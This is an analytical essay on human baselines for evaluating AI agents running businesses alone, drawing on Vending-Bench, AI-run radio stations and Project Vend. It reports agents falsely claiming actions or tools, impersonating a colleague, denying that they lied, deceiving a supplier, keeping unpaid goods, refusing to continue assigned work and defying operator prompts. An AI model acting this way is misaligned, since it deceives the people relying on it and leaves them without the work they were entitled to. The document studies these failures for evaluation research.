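# Human baselines for judging AI agent failures on long, solitary, low-feedback tasks

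## What a human baseline is, and what makes a task long, solitary and low in feedback

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on a task that researchers also give to an AI system. Without one, the AI's score is hard to interpret, because 60% on an unfamiliar test could be poor or remarkable depending on how well people do. The comparison is fairly easy to arrange for exam questions, but much harder for trials in which an AI agent works alone for days or weeks at a continuing job, such as running a small business.

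Agents in such trials sometimes fail in odd ways. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business roles, launched four internet radio stations, each run by a different language model with $20 of starting money and an instruction to turn a profit. According to Radio Online's *AI-Run Radio Experiment Reveals Distinct Personalities*, the presenting ranged from calm and polished to repetitive and conspiracy-minded. A person might have done better, but readers who think so are probably picturing a presenter with a producer, a rota and time off. Few trials contain the evidence to show whether someone would have done better in the agent's place, alone and with the agent's tools. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) point out in *AppSci-Bench* that baselines without AI are rare in tests of agents.

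### The agent and its harness

An agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop with little or no human input. It reads the situation, calls a tool (to send an email or look up a price, for example), reads the result and repeats. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that assembles what the model reads, carries out its tool calls, keeps track of progress and schedules checks. Some harnesses also prompt the model to carry on when it stops calling tools. The choice of harness can change a score substantially. When Srivastava and colleagues tested models on building working business software, Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7% in one harness and 59.1%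 in another. The second harness did not enforce the first one's limits on time and turns, so the gap is not due to design alone. A human baseline therefore compares people with a particular model in a particular harness.

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can read at once, measured in tokens, or fragments of words. Long runs produce more text than fits in the window. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which simulates a vending-machine business, the agent usually received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history at each step and had to keep anything older in notes. According to Anthropic, models recall the contents of the window less accurately as it fills, which limits the benefit of a larger window.

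An engineer at Anthropic distinguishes two common remedies used by builders of harnesses. Compaction replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary, and the same agent continues. A context reset empties the window and starts the model again with only its saved files or notes. The nearest human equivalent of a reset is a shift change in which the new worker has a logbook but nobody to ask. The statement "the agent worked alone for three weeks" is therefore ambiguous. If the agent was reset often, the fair human comparison might be a series of strangers who share a logbook, rather than one tired person.

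### Duration, solitude and scarce feedback

The tasks that cause the trouble combine three conditions, and ordinary jobs show that each can occur without the others.

Duration is the time a worker spends on the task without a break or, for an agent, a reset. A restaurant cook on a double shift works for a long time, but has colleagues nearby and hears about a bad plate within minutes. Solitude is the absence of anyone who could help, correct or relieve the worker. A plumber in an empty house is alone, but only for an hour or so, and can see whether the leak has stopped. Feedback is low when the worker seldom learns whether an action was right. A proofreader in a busy office has people to talk to and goes home at five, but rarely hears about the misprints that got through. A night guard at a remote warehouse may work under all three conditions.

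Duration, solitude and scarce feedback are worth separating because they call for different remedies. Breaks help with duration, a colleague or supervisor with solitude, and regular checks on results with scarce feedback. If an agent fails in a trial that imposed all three conditions, the trial alone doesn't show which remedy to choose. The same caution applies to evidence about people. The vigilance decrement, the fall in people's detection of rare signals as a watch goes on, is a finding about time on task and doesn't support conclusions about loneliness.

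Each condition also has to be adapted somewhat before it applies to both a person and a machine. Wang and colleagues describe a run that shows why. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

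Whether the run was a long task depends on the measure. It lasted 22 minutes, which is short for an office worker, but it contained 98 actions by the agent. Only two of those actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single count defines a long task. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of information, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors across repeated interactions. They also separate the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, since repeated failures can stretch twenty operations into eighty. This distinction matters when matching a person to an agent, because the run's 81 turns of waiting were a symptom of the failure, and it would be a mistake to include them in the human's instructions as part of the job. A person and an agent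 who work for the same number of hours will also not make the same number of decisions, so a baseline can match only hours or decisions unless someone controls the pace.

A person working alone loses both help and company. An agent can lack help in the same way, because it may be unable to reach somebody who will answer. Whether a machine can lack company in any comparable sense is an open question. People working alone in a trial might therefore do badly because they lack company, a difficulty the agent may not have faced, and describing both as working "alone" would hide this difference. An agent working alongside other software agents is still solitary in the sense that matters here if none of them will notice a mistake.

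Scarce feedback is different from unused feedback. In the waiting run, two of the agent's observations contained evidence of the error. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six systems of cooperating agents and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and many lasted only a few dozen steps or fewer, so these figures don't indicate how often agents ignore evidence on tasks that last weeks. They do show that agents can ignore evidence on short tasks and when working with other agents. If the evidence was on the screen, a lack of feedback is a poor explanation for the failure, and the useful test is whether people looking at the same screen would have noticed the evidence.

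### Three baselines for two decisions

"How would a person have done?" can mean several things, and the answers can point in opposite directions.

A matched human baseline measures how people perform when their information, tools, duration, solitude and feedback are as close as possible to the agent's. A working-arrangement baseline measures how people perform when the job runs as it normally does, with breaks, shifts, colleagues and supervisors. An estimated baseline is a calculation or guess about human performance, made without measuring anyone.

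Suppose a firm has an agent reorder stock for three weeks, and in six of ten runs it stops placing orders. Ten people then do the job alone through the same interface, and five of them stop too. The firm's usual team, which works in shifts under a supervisor, lets the orders lapse in one three-week period out of ten. (The numbers are invented.) The lone workers' results show that the conditions are hard on people as well, so there is little reason yet to blame the failure on something peculiar to language models. The comparison with the usual team matters for deciding whether to hand over the job, and the agent plainly does too badly to take over, at least without the supervision the team has. If only one of the ten lone workers had stopped, the agent itself would be a more likely cause of the failure, but the firm's decision would be the same.

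Using one baseline for the other's purpose leads to wrong conclusions. The team had help, so its record doesn't show that the agent has a defect that people lack. The lone workers' record doesn't justify deploying the agent, because the firm would never have assigned one employee to work in isolation for three weeks.

An estimate of what a sensible shopkeeper would have earned may be a useful yardstick, but it leaves out the boredom and mistakes, such as misreading a delivery date, that can affect a real person's results. Sometimes an estimate is all there is. For that case, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, sensibly says that developers should explain why a human comparison was inappropriate or infeasible and describe how they obtained any expert judgments they used instead. Where there was a human baseline, the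 standard calls for the number of participants, their qualifications and recruitment, the test conditions and any differences from the AI's version. The same details would be just as useful in a report on a shop run by an AI agent.

Few real baselines fit one type exactly. Srivastava and colleagues had two people attempt each of seven software-building tasks under conditions close to the agent's. The participants could question the same simulated client, work in the same development environment and submit their work for the same scoring, with a soft limit of four hours. They could also use an AI coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agent used, so the baseline measures people with access to that model. The comparison averaged the agent's results over three successful builds, leaving out any attempts that failed outright.

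Even so, the results show why a roughly matched baseline is useful. On a task that involved building a customer-service agent for a bank, the AI agent scored 0.09 out of 1. The two people scored 0.09 and 0.21, so the agent's low score could reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a weakness particular to the agent. On a task about checking supplier invoices, both people scored 0.99 and the agent averaged 0.72, a gap that the difficulty of the task does not explain. Two people per task is weak evidence for either conclusion. The tasks also lasted hours and came with a client to talk to and a way to test the work, so they cannot serve as a baseline for weeks of unsupervised shopkeeping.

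### Inflated humans and unfair tests

Comparative psychologists have argued for more than a century about how to compare minds that live and are tested under different conditions. Two of their ideas apply here.

In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the bias of setting the standard for an ability at the human level while exaggerating what people typically do. Animals fail tests set this way, and most people would usually fail them too. Buckner was mainly criticizing the debate over whether chimpanzees understand what others see and think. Some sceptics demanded an abstract, all-purpose kind of mind-reading while conceding that people seldom rely on it in everyday life.

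The bias is harmful in practice because it hides the help that people get. In an example from the animal literature, Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, describes experimenters who tested children on the lap of a familiar caregiver but tested chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. The lap seems irrelevant to anyone who already believes that the human ability is robust. The imagined radio presenter's producer is easy to overlook for the same reason. Buckner accuses critics of AI of the same bias, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how it might affect tests of grammar, with evaluators expecting near-perfect accuracy from a model while disregarding people's slips.

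Buckner's argument has limits. Buckner grants that biased reasoning can still reach the right answer, and a matched baseline may well show that people easily handle a task an agent failed. It is also reasonable to demand better than human reliability from a system that controls money or medicine, as long as that demand isn't presented as a description of how reliable people are.

The second idea is the distinction between competence, what a system knows or can do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction, which comes from linguistics, to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A system may fail because it lacks an ability or because something prevents it from showing an ability it has. Firestone recommends, among other things, putting people under the machine's constraints and seeing whether they begin to behave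 like it. For instance, image classifiers that had to choose from a fixed list of labels had confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects such as a crossword puzzle. This seemed to show that they see very differently from people. But when Zhou and Firestone gave people the same patterns and a similarly restricted choice, their answers agreed with the machines' more often than chance would predict.

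That experiment is a small example of a matched human baseline. Matching the conditions does not always explain a machine's worse performance. Firestone also discusses image classifiers that stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a trivial task for people, and finds that differences in the testing conditions do not account for the gap. A gap that remains after a fair comparison is much stronger evidence than one that has never been tested that way.

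Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the habit of treating every failure by a model as proof that it lacks the ability under test, when something else may have caused the failure. For example, the engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work prematurely as it neared what it treated as the end of its context window. Compaction did not fix this, but context resets did, so it would have been wrong to conclude that the model could not do the remaining work. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely lacked the tendency and could work through in one continuous session. Stopping early was still a real failure, because it would have left a customer with a half-built application whatever the cause.

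## Checking what the agent was compared with: Vending-Bench and its one human player

Vending-Bench is unusual among trials of agents running a business alone because a person also played it. Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, published the results in February 2025, and the models they tested are now long out of date. The human comparison still matters because press reports on the trial have described people as steadier than agents and agents as better than people, though the human evidence for both descriptions comes from one person who played for five hours.

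### The game and the scores

The player starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The player has to find wholesalers through a search engine, order goods by email, set prices, restock the machine and collect the cash. A second AI agent, the sub-agent, does the physical work on the player's instructions. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from prices, product range, weekday, season and weather. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. The player can also skip to the next morning, when a report shows what sold and whether any email has arrived.

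Feedback is frequent, since the player hears about sales every day, but a report of no sales doesn't explain what went wrong.

Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the player could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. For the agents, this usually meant five to ten hours of computing. If a model replied without using a tool, the harness sent it an automatic reminder to continue its mission. The score was net worth at the end, counting cash and any unsold stock at its wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson report five runs for each model and one for the human. These are some of their results:

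| Player | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 25 |

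Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was more than two and a half times the human's result, but its net worth rose in only three of its five runs, and in at least one run it sold nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well in one run and failed within days in the other four. A single run of either model could have been badly misleading, and the human's result in the table comes from a single run.

Gemini 2.0 Pro's row probably describes only one run as well. Its average result is the same as its worst, to the cent, and its average sales are the same as its lowest. Five separate runs would be very unlikely to produce those matches.

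### From a late delivery to the FBI

Most of the collapses began with the same small mistake. When the agent placed an order, it received a confirmation email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods were already in storage and told the sub-agent to put them in the machine. But deliveries could come later in the day, so the sub-agent found nothing and reported an error. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again later.

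In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which covered about 18 simulated days, the agent misread the rules as saying that the business failed after ten days without a sale, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched the web for emergency contacts and emailed an executive team that did not exist. By message 245, it was giving formal notice that the business would close.

The business had not closed, so the $2 fee continued. The agent described the charges as unauthorised, first in an email to "all departments" and then in a report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. When the harness sent a reminder to carry on, the agent replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could now deal with the matter. After further reminders, it wrote an imitation of a crime database and a notice that cited the laws of physics, and the last message, number 1,076,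 was blank.

The imitation database in this run listed $24 as stolen, which is twelve days of fees, and $476 as still under attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst score in the table is also $476. If that score belongs to this run, the agent declared the business dead while it still had 95% of its starting money. Nearly two-thirds of the run's messages came after the agent first refused to continue, so much of its strangest writing was a response to automated reminders to continue with a business it had declared dead. For a fair comparison, a human player would need to receive the same reminders.

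The worst run by OpenAI's o3-mini began with the same mistake about a delivery. The agent then wrote that it was using the appropriate tool to move to the next day, but it did not call the tool. When the harness sent its reminder, the agent wrote almost the same sentence again. It made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. The human player selected tools through a purpose-built interface, so they probably could not have failed in this way.

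Other models failed differently. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting balance. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its $272.50 payment without sending the goods. The supplier had sent them, but the agent had checked its inventory only once, before they arrived. It then sent emails threatening legal action, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second, and eventually demanded more than $30,000.

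A collapse was not always final. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed, and hundreds of messages later its output included pleas for something else to do. It then began to narrate its actions as a story, and in that style it returned to an old email, inferred from the date that the goods had arrived, and got the machine restocked. It went on to make some sales, so an evaluator who had stopped the run at the first refusal would have been wrong to record a permanent failure.

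### Whether full memory explains the collapses

The agents' 30,000-token memory limit may seem an obvious cause of their failures. Backlund and Petersson tested one version of this idea, that agents deteriorate because they have more and more text to read. Across the nine models, the correlation between the average day the memory filled up and the average day sales stopped was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that growing input could not be the whole explanation.

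The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is poor evidence for it. The correlation is calculated from only nine averages, and one model affects it heavily. Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose row seems to describe one run, stopped selling on day 25 and would not have filled its memory until day 111. Without that model, the correlation in the published figures rises to 0.81.

The higher figure doesn't show that full memory causes collapses either. A model that writes a lot each day fills its memory in fewer simulated days. It also uses up its 2,000 messages in fewer days, so it has less time to make sales. Both numbers could therefore rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

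On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its own did. If the growing amount of text in memory were the cause, agents should deteriorate while their memory is filling, but Sonnet stopped long after its memory was full. Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. It did worse with more memory, so a simple shortage of memory is an unlikely cause of that model's failures, although the runs varied a lot.

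None of these results rules out forgetting. Once the memory is full, each new message pushes out an old one, so an agent that fails 51 days later may have lost something it needed and never wrote down. Whether the person could scroll back through old messages therefore matters for the human baseline, but the paper does not specify this. The person did use the scratchpad to note suppliers' email addresses and account numbers.

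Financial pressure had a less predictable effect. When Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 fee for GPT-4o mini, its sales did not rise, and the agent tended to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. With a $5 fee, every run ended before day 100.

### The human player

The human player took the model's place in a chat interface, writing text and choosing tools. They had no prior knowledge of the task and had to work it out from the same instructions as the models and from what happened in the simulation. In these respects, the player's conditions matched the models' well, and better than in many later baselines. The player's five hours were also close to the length of a short agent run.

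The person did respectably, selling 344 items. They negotiated prices, bought a wide range of goods to find out what sold, and looked up historical sales statistics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that sales were better on certain days, but the person never did.

The human finished behind o3-mini in the table but, by a rough calculation, gained more per simulated day. The human's net worth rose by $344 in 67 simulated days, or about $5 a day. On average, o3-mini's sales stopped on day 86, about 80% of the way through the run, which implies a run of roughly 107 days and a gain of less than $4 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained around $14 a day and stays ahead of both on either measure.

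A bigger problem is that the human run was short. The person was still making sales when it ended on day 67, which the table records as 100% of the run. Six of the nine models had, on average, stopped selling by then, so the person did outlast them. But the two best models kept selling until days 86 and 102, and the decline in daily tool use that Backlund and Petersson saw in all the models became marked only after about day 120. The person's five hours of play did not get that far, so nobody knows whether they would have kept going.

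The paper also does not say who the player was, how Backlund and Petersson recruited them, whether the player took breaks or whether anyone else was in the room. The STREAM standard asks for these details, among others, in another field. A colleague's performance over an afternoon would be a poor guide to how a stranger would perform working alone for a week.

### The claim that people vary less

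Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that one human run cannot show how much people vary. They still expect human results to vary much less than the models' results. Their specific support is the player's own estimate that bankruptcy would be very unlikely, however many times the person played.

This baseline is an estimate by someone who had just finished the game successfully. It may well be right, since running out of money is easy to avoid in a game where doing almost nothing costs $2 a day. But that also makes bankruptcy the wrong failure to ask about. No model's worst run ended with a net worth below $157, and the agents' most striking failures were to stop working and to misread the situation. A person could be sure of avoiding bankruptcy and still get bored in the third hour and start clicking through the days.

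Two other remarks in the paper have the same weakness. Backlund and Petersson write that a human could have recovered fully from the late-delivery problem, for example by waiting for the next email. That is plausible, but they don't report whether their player ever had a late delivery. They also write that humans perform well on Vending-Bench because people are good at filtering out what is unimportant. One participant is not enough to support a claim about humans in general, and the explanation is an example of the inflated human standard that Buckner warned about.

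Press coverage went further, in both directions. The Decoder's *As a virtual vending machine manager, AI swings from business smarts to paranoia* contrasts the models' meltdowns with a human who "delivered steady performance in their single run". The article acknowledges that there was only one run, but one run cannot show whether a player is steady across runs. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* draws the opposite lesson, that agents can outperform humans in simulations. The simulation it describes is Vending-Bench, where the best agents outperformed a single beginner.

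By November 2025, the worst runs of several newer models on the original test had ended above the human's $844.05. This erased the human's lead in the worst-run column, which in February had been the best argument for human reliability. It doesn't show that the models had become more reliable than people, since there was still only one human run to compare them with.

### Vending-Bench 2 and the $63,000 that nobody earned

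Andon Labs has since replaced the test with a harder one, described in *Vending-Bench 2*. Some suppliers now try to cheat the agent, deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. A run covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, so unsold stock no longer counts. The instructions tell the agent that its employer will provide no help or support, but it has better tools for notes and reminders than before.

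Scores have risen quickly. On 15 November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reported an average of $16,484.21 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and $15,514.70 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The leading models also no longer typically show the slow collapse seen in 2025. Andon Labs finds that the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of deterioration, and are good at getting low prices. Weak results still occur, however. Grok 4.3, which started with $500, averaged $35 in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

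These figures come with no human score, and there appears to be no published human run of the second test. Andon Labs instead calculated that a "good" strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 in a year. The other 63 days presumably allow for finding suppliers and getting started. The company used the $63,000 figure to show how much room the models had to improve, and it is sensible for that purpose.

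The research group Epoch AI has since described the figure as Andon Labs' estimate of what "a strong human strategy" could reach, and concluded that even the top models capture only a small fraction of "skilled-human performance". That conclusion treats the figure as measured performance, although it was calculated for a strategy and no skilled human has performed the task.

How good Gemini 4 Carbon looks depends heavily on the comparison. It reaches 26% of the $63,000 estimated for a "good" strategy, which looks mediocre. But it gained an average of about $44 a day over the year, while the only person known to have played either version gained about $5 a day. These figures don't show that the model is nine times better than a human, because the two tests have different rules and that person was a beginner measured only over the opening weeks. Still, the "good" strategy earns about forty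 times as much per day as the one human result, so the estimate shouldn't be called human performance until a person has achieved it.

### What a new human run would have to match

A comparable human baseline would be harder to set up for Vending-Bench 2 than for the original, partly because of what the models now know. The human player in 2025 had no prior knowledge of the task, but Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the published paper, such as each product having its own price sensitivity and base level of sales. According to 新智元, the agent suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and that customers' complaints were there to test it. It was partly right, since the test includes both on purpose.

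The knowledge didn't obviously help Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth with $9,628.48. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to this caution. A human participant would also know that the shop was simulated, but would not normally have read the paper behind it. Whether or not the experimenters gave participants that paper, some difference would remain between the person and at least one of the models.

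A bank balance also doesn't show how honestly a player earned it. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged prices about a fifth lower than the model had really paid. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Some human participants would refuse to do such things, and others would treat them as part of the game. If the honest participants earned less, their lower scores would not show whether they had lost track of their orders.

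Cost is a weak excuse for the lack of human players. A simulated year would take about 27 hours at the 2025 player's pace, although the harder rules would probably slow people down. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that comes to about $820 per person, close to the $810 in fees for a single run by GPT-6 Astra.

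## Describing failures in trials that had no human comparison: radio stations and shops run by agents

Vending-Bench had one human player, but the best-known trials in real businesses had none. Agents ran radio stations, vending machines, a shop and a café, and most readers heard about the failures as funny stories. Precise descriptions of these failures are still useful because they let someone look for the same behaviour in people.

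### Describe the behaviour before naming it

A usable description covers what the agent did, how often, and out of how many opportunities. It also covers when the behaviour began and stopped, what happened just before it began, and what stopped it. Explanations come afterwards and are labelled as such.

The order matters because a word like "burnout" already implies a cause. Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station* (2026) attributed one agent's attempts to leave its station to "burnout concerns", and ThePrint's *Four chatbots ran radio stations for months. 'DJ Claude' tried to quit* (2026) described the same agent as exhausted. But ThePrint also quoted the agent, which said it was stopping "Not because I'm tired, or because the task is hard", and gave as its reason that the show had no listeners and benefited nobody. A model's account of its motives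 may be wrong, but this one is the only direct evidence of motive in the article, and it contradicts the label. The label also affects the choice of remedy, since exhaustion would call for rest or shorter shifts, which would not give the station an audience.

The word "lying" raises a similar problem. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines that the company had placed in offices, each run by one or more agents. One GPT-5 agent told staff about a script it used to fill Amazon shopping carts, although it had no such tool. When a staff member asked whether it was lying, the agent denied it and gave a name for the script and a list of its inputs. Andon Labs thinks the episode resembles intentional deception, but acknowledges that deception is hard to distinguish from forgetting or from hallucination, a model's confident invention of facts. Researchers can avoid choosing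 between these explanations by recording that the agent described a tool it did not have and kept to the story when directly challenged. They could also count the same behaviour in people.

### Counting the radio failures

Each of Andon Labs' four radio agents bought songs, planned a schedule, answered listeners' calls and checked audience figures. Andon Labs told them that, as far as they knew, they would broadcast forever. According to the company's *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), published on 13 May, they had been running for half a year. However, the company's dates for the Gemini station begin on 10 December, five months before publication.

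The table combines the company's dates and counts with those in The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*.

| Model | On air | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10–17 December | Presented naturally at first; after 96 hours, began to follow accounts of disasters with ironic songs |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December–28 April | Said "Stay in the manifest" 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 times by 14 January; used one template in about 99% of its commentary for 84 days |
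| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Before a change of model in April | Took up a political cause, then trade unions and working hours; tried to quit |
| An earlier Grok model | Before May | Repeated one weather message every three minutes for 84 days |
| Grok 4.3 | From May | Included spoken text in about 3% of 5,404 messages |

The agent's 229 daily uses of a catchphrase average about one every six minutes. Ordinary stations also repeat their slogans between songs on purpose, so this rate may not indicate a breakdown, and the figure doesn't show how many chances the agent had to speak. The 99% figure is better evidence because it gives a proportion. Nearly every piece of commentary had the same paragraph structure, jargon and sign-off, under one of eight show names that rotated with the time of day.

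One weather message every three minutes adds up to about 40,000 repetitions. Anyone investigating such a regular failure should check what the harness sent the model each time. If it kept sending the same stale forecast, the failure was partly due to the harness.

Both streaks lasted 84 days, but that number partly reflects how long Andon Labs waited before replacing the model, so it doesn't show how long either agent would have continued. ThePrint reports that Grok's weather messages continued until the model version changed. Gemini 3 Flash's streak probably also ended only because the company replaced the model. Gemini went off the air on 28 April, and 84 days before that was early February, when Andon Labs noticed that the template had taken over.

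Reports on these agents should give hours on air as well as dates, because calendar days are a poor unit for comparing them with human presenters. A station that broadcasts around the clock is on air for 2,016 hours in 84 days. A presenter with a four-hour show every weekday would take almost two years to reach that total. The Gemini station was already short of material after its first 96 hours, but the same presenter would take nearly five weeks to fill that much airtime.

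### The agent that tried to quit

In one of its long broadcasts, which The Decoder dates to 4 March, the Claude agent said that the system was "designed to keep me performing" and directed listeners to immigration justice organisations.

"Tried to quit" is too vague to compare with anything a person does. A presenter can walk out of the studio, but when an agent announces that it is stopping, the harness can call the model again. It would be more useful to know how many times the agent announced this, how many minutes of silence followed, and whether it resumed without a prompt.

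Andon Labs sent the agent automated messages encouraging it to keep the station going, and the company says that the agent treated them as coming from an authority figure and grew defiant. If those messages had started by 4 March, "designed to keep me performing" was a fair description of the harness. Some of the protest may have been a response to this prodding, as with the reminders in Vending-Bench. The instruction to broadcast forever may also have contributed, since it gave the agent an unusual working arrangement to object to.

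The agent's complaints about its audience are easier to check because it had access to listener figures. An evaluator could compare each complaint with the last figure the agent had seen. If that figure was zero, the complaint was accurate, and the agent failed at most by refusing to continue.

### What else could explain the differences between stations

Andon Labs changed models partway through, and several accounts attribute a failure to the wrong one. ThePrint and Android Authority name Opus 4.7 as the Claude station's model, but The Decoder reports that Haiku 4.5 tried to quit and that the station has apparently been more stable since Opus took over. The Decoder credits Gemini 3.1 Pro with the good early broadcasts, although that model did not start until 30 April. Android Authority reports that the pairing of disasters with pop songs lasted nearly three months. Andon Labs places it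 in the first week, under Gemini 3 Pro, and describes a different problem, the jargon, after the switch to Flash. Android Authority's figure may come from the 84 days of the template, which was a separate behaviour.

Changing the model isn't a clean experiment either. If the new model is given the station's conversation history, it starts with weeks of the old model's phrases in its context, and any odd behaviour could come from the new model, the old text or both. Separating these causes would require running one copy of the new model with the history and another without it.

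Andon Labs partly blames the stations' simple harness for their poor business results. Together, the four stations made one sponsorship deal, worth $45. The company has since moved the stations to the harness it uses for its shop and café, so any later improvement may not be due to better models.

Each model also ran only one station. Andon Labs says that the Claude agent's fixation on a shooting by immigration officers in Minneapolis was "probably arbitrary" and that different news would likely have led it to take up a different cause. A second Claude station might therefore have sounded very different, and it is unknown whether its agent would also have tried to quit.

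Very little went wrong at the GPT station. It mentioned real political figures or organisations 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times in a day, while every other station passed 100 on several days. The instruction to broadcast forever doesn't make every model fail in these ways, since the GPT agent had it too. But one station is only weak evidence that GPT models are reliable.

Finally, Andon Labs chose which excerpts to publish, and it has an interest in attracting attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the company's San Francisco shop had no clear purpose except as a marketing tool. Counts made over a station's whole output are harder to select for effect than a single strange broadcast, but they can also mislead. The GPT station had the most varied vocabulary, with a type-token ratio (the number of different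 words divided by the total number of words) of 35%. This ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, so a station that talks less will score higher for that reason alone, unless the samples are of equal length.

### Project Vend: failures despite constant feedback

A lack of feedback can't explain most of the failures in Project Vend, in which a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Customers wrote to Claudius on Slack, a workplace chat service, and employees of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, restocked the fridge. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, nevertheless described the premise as a business run "with no human input".

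In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, corrections often didn't last. An employee asked why Claudius offered a 25% staff discount when staff made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, and within days was offering them again. The measure to record for a failure like this is the time between the correction and the relapse. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and also called memory a substantial problem.

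Anthropic wrote that Claudius had performed worse than one would expect of a human manager. This baseline is an estimate, and it is more convincing for some mistakes than for others. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Most managers would presumably have accepted the offer. It is harder to guess how a person would cope with customers who kept trying to trick them. Andon Labs reported several such attempts on most days at each of its vending-machine sites.

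Andon Labs made a similar guess in its *Safety Report*. After an agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 during a promotion, the company wrote that "a human would never make such a mistake", although no person had done the same job for comparison.

Anthropic's account of Claudius's "identity crisis" is more useful than its title because it gives the events in order. On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody by that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their goods in a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails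 to Anthropic's security team.

The episode ended after Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with security that never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. It then went back to work.

Two of the escalations came straight after people had corrected the agent, so more feedback is not an obvious remedy, at least in the form of blunt contradiction. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. It notes that parts of the setup were deceptive, since Claudius was using Slack when its instructions said email, and it declines to draw general conclusions from one example.

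### What improved in phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius's shop did much better in its second phase, when weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The models were newer, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic and Andon Labs also rewrote the instructions and added tools, including customer records, reminders and a display of what each item had cost. They required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes.

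They also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Afterwards the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the shop gave money away in other ways, as refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of asking for deals. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of its chief executive.

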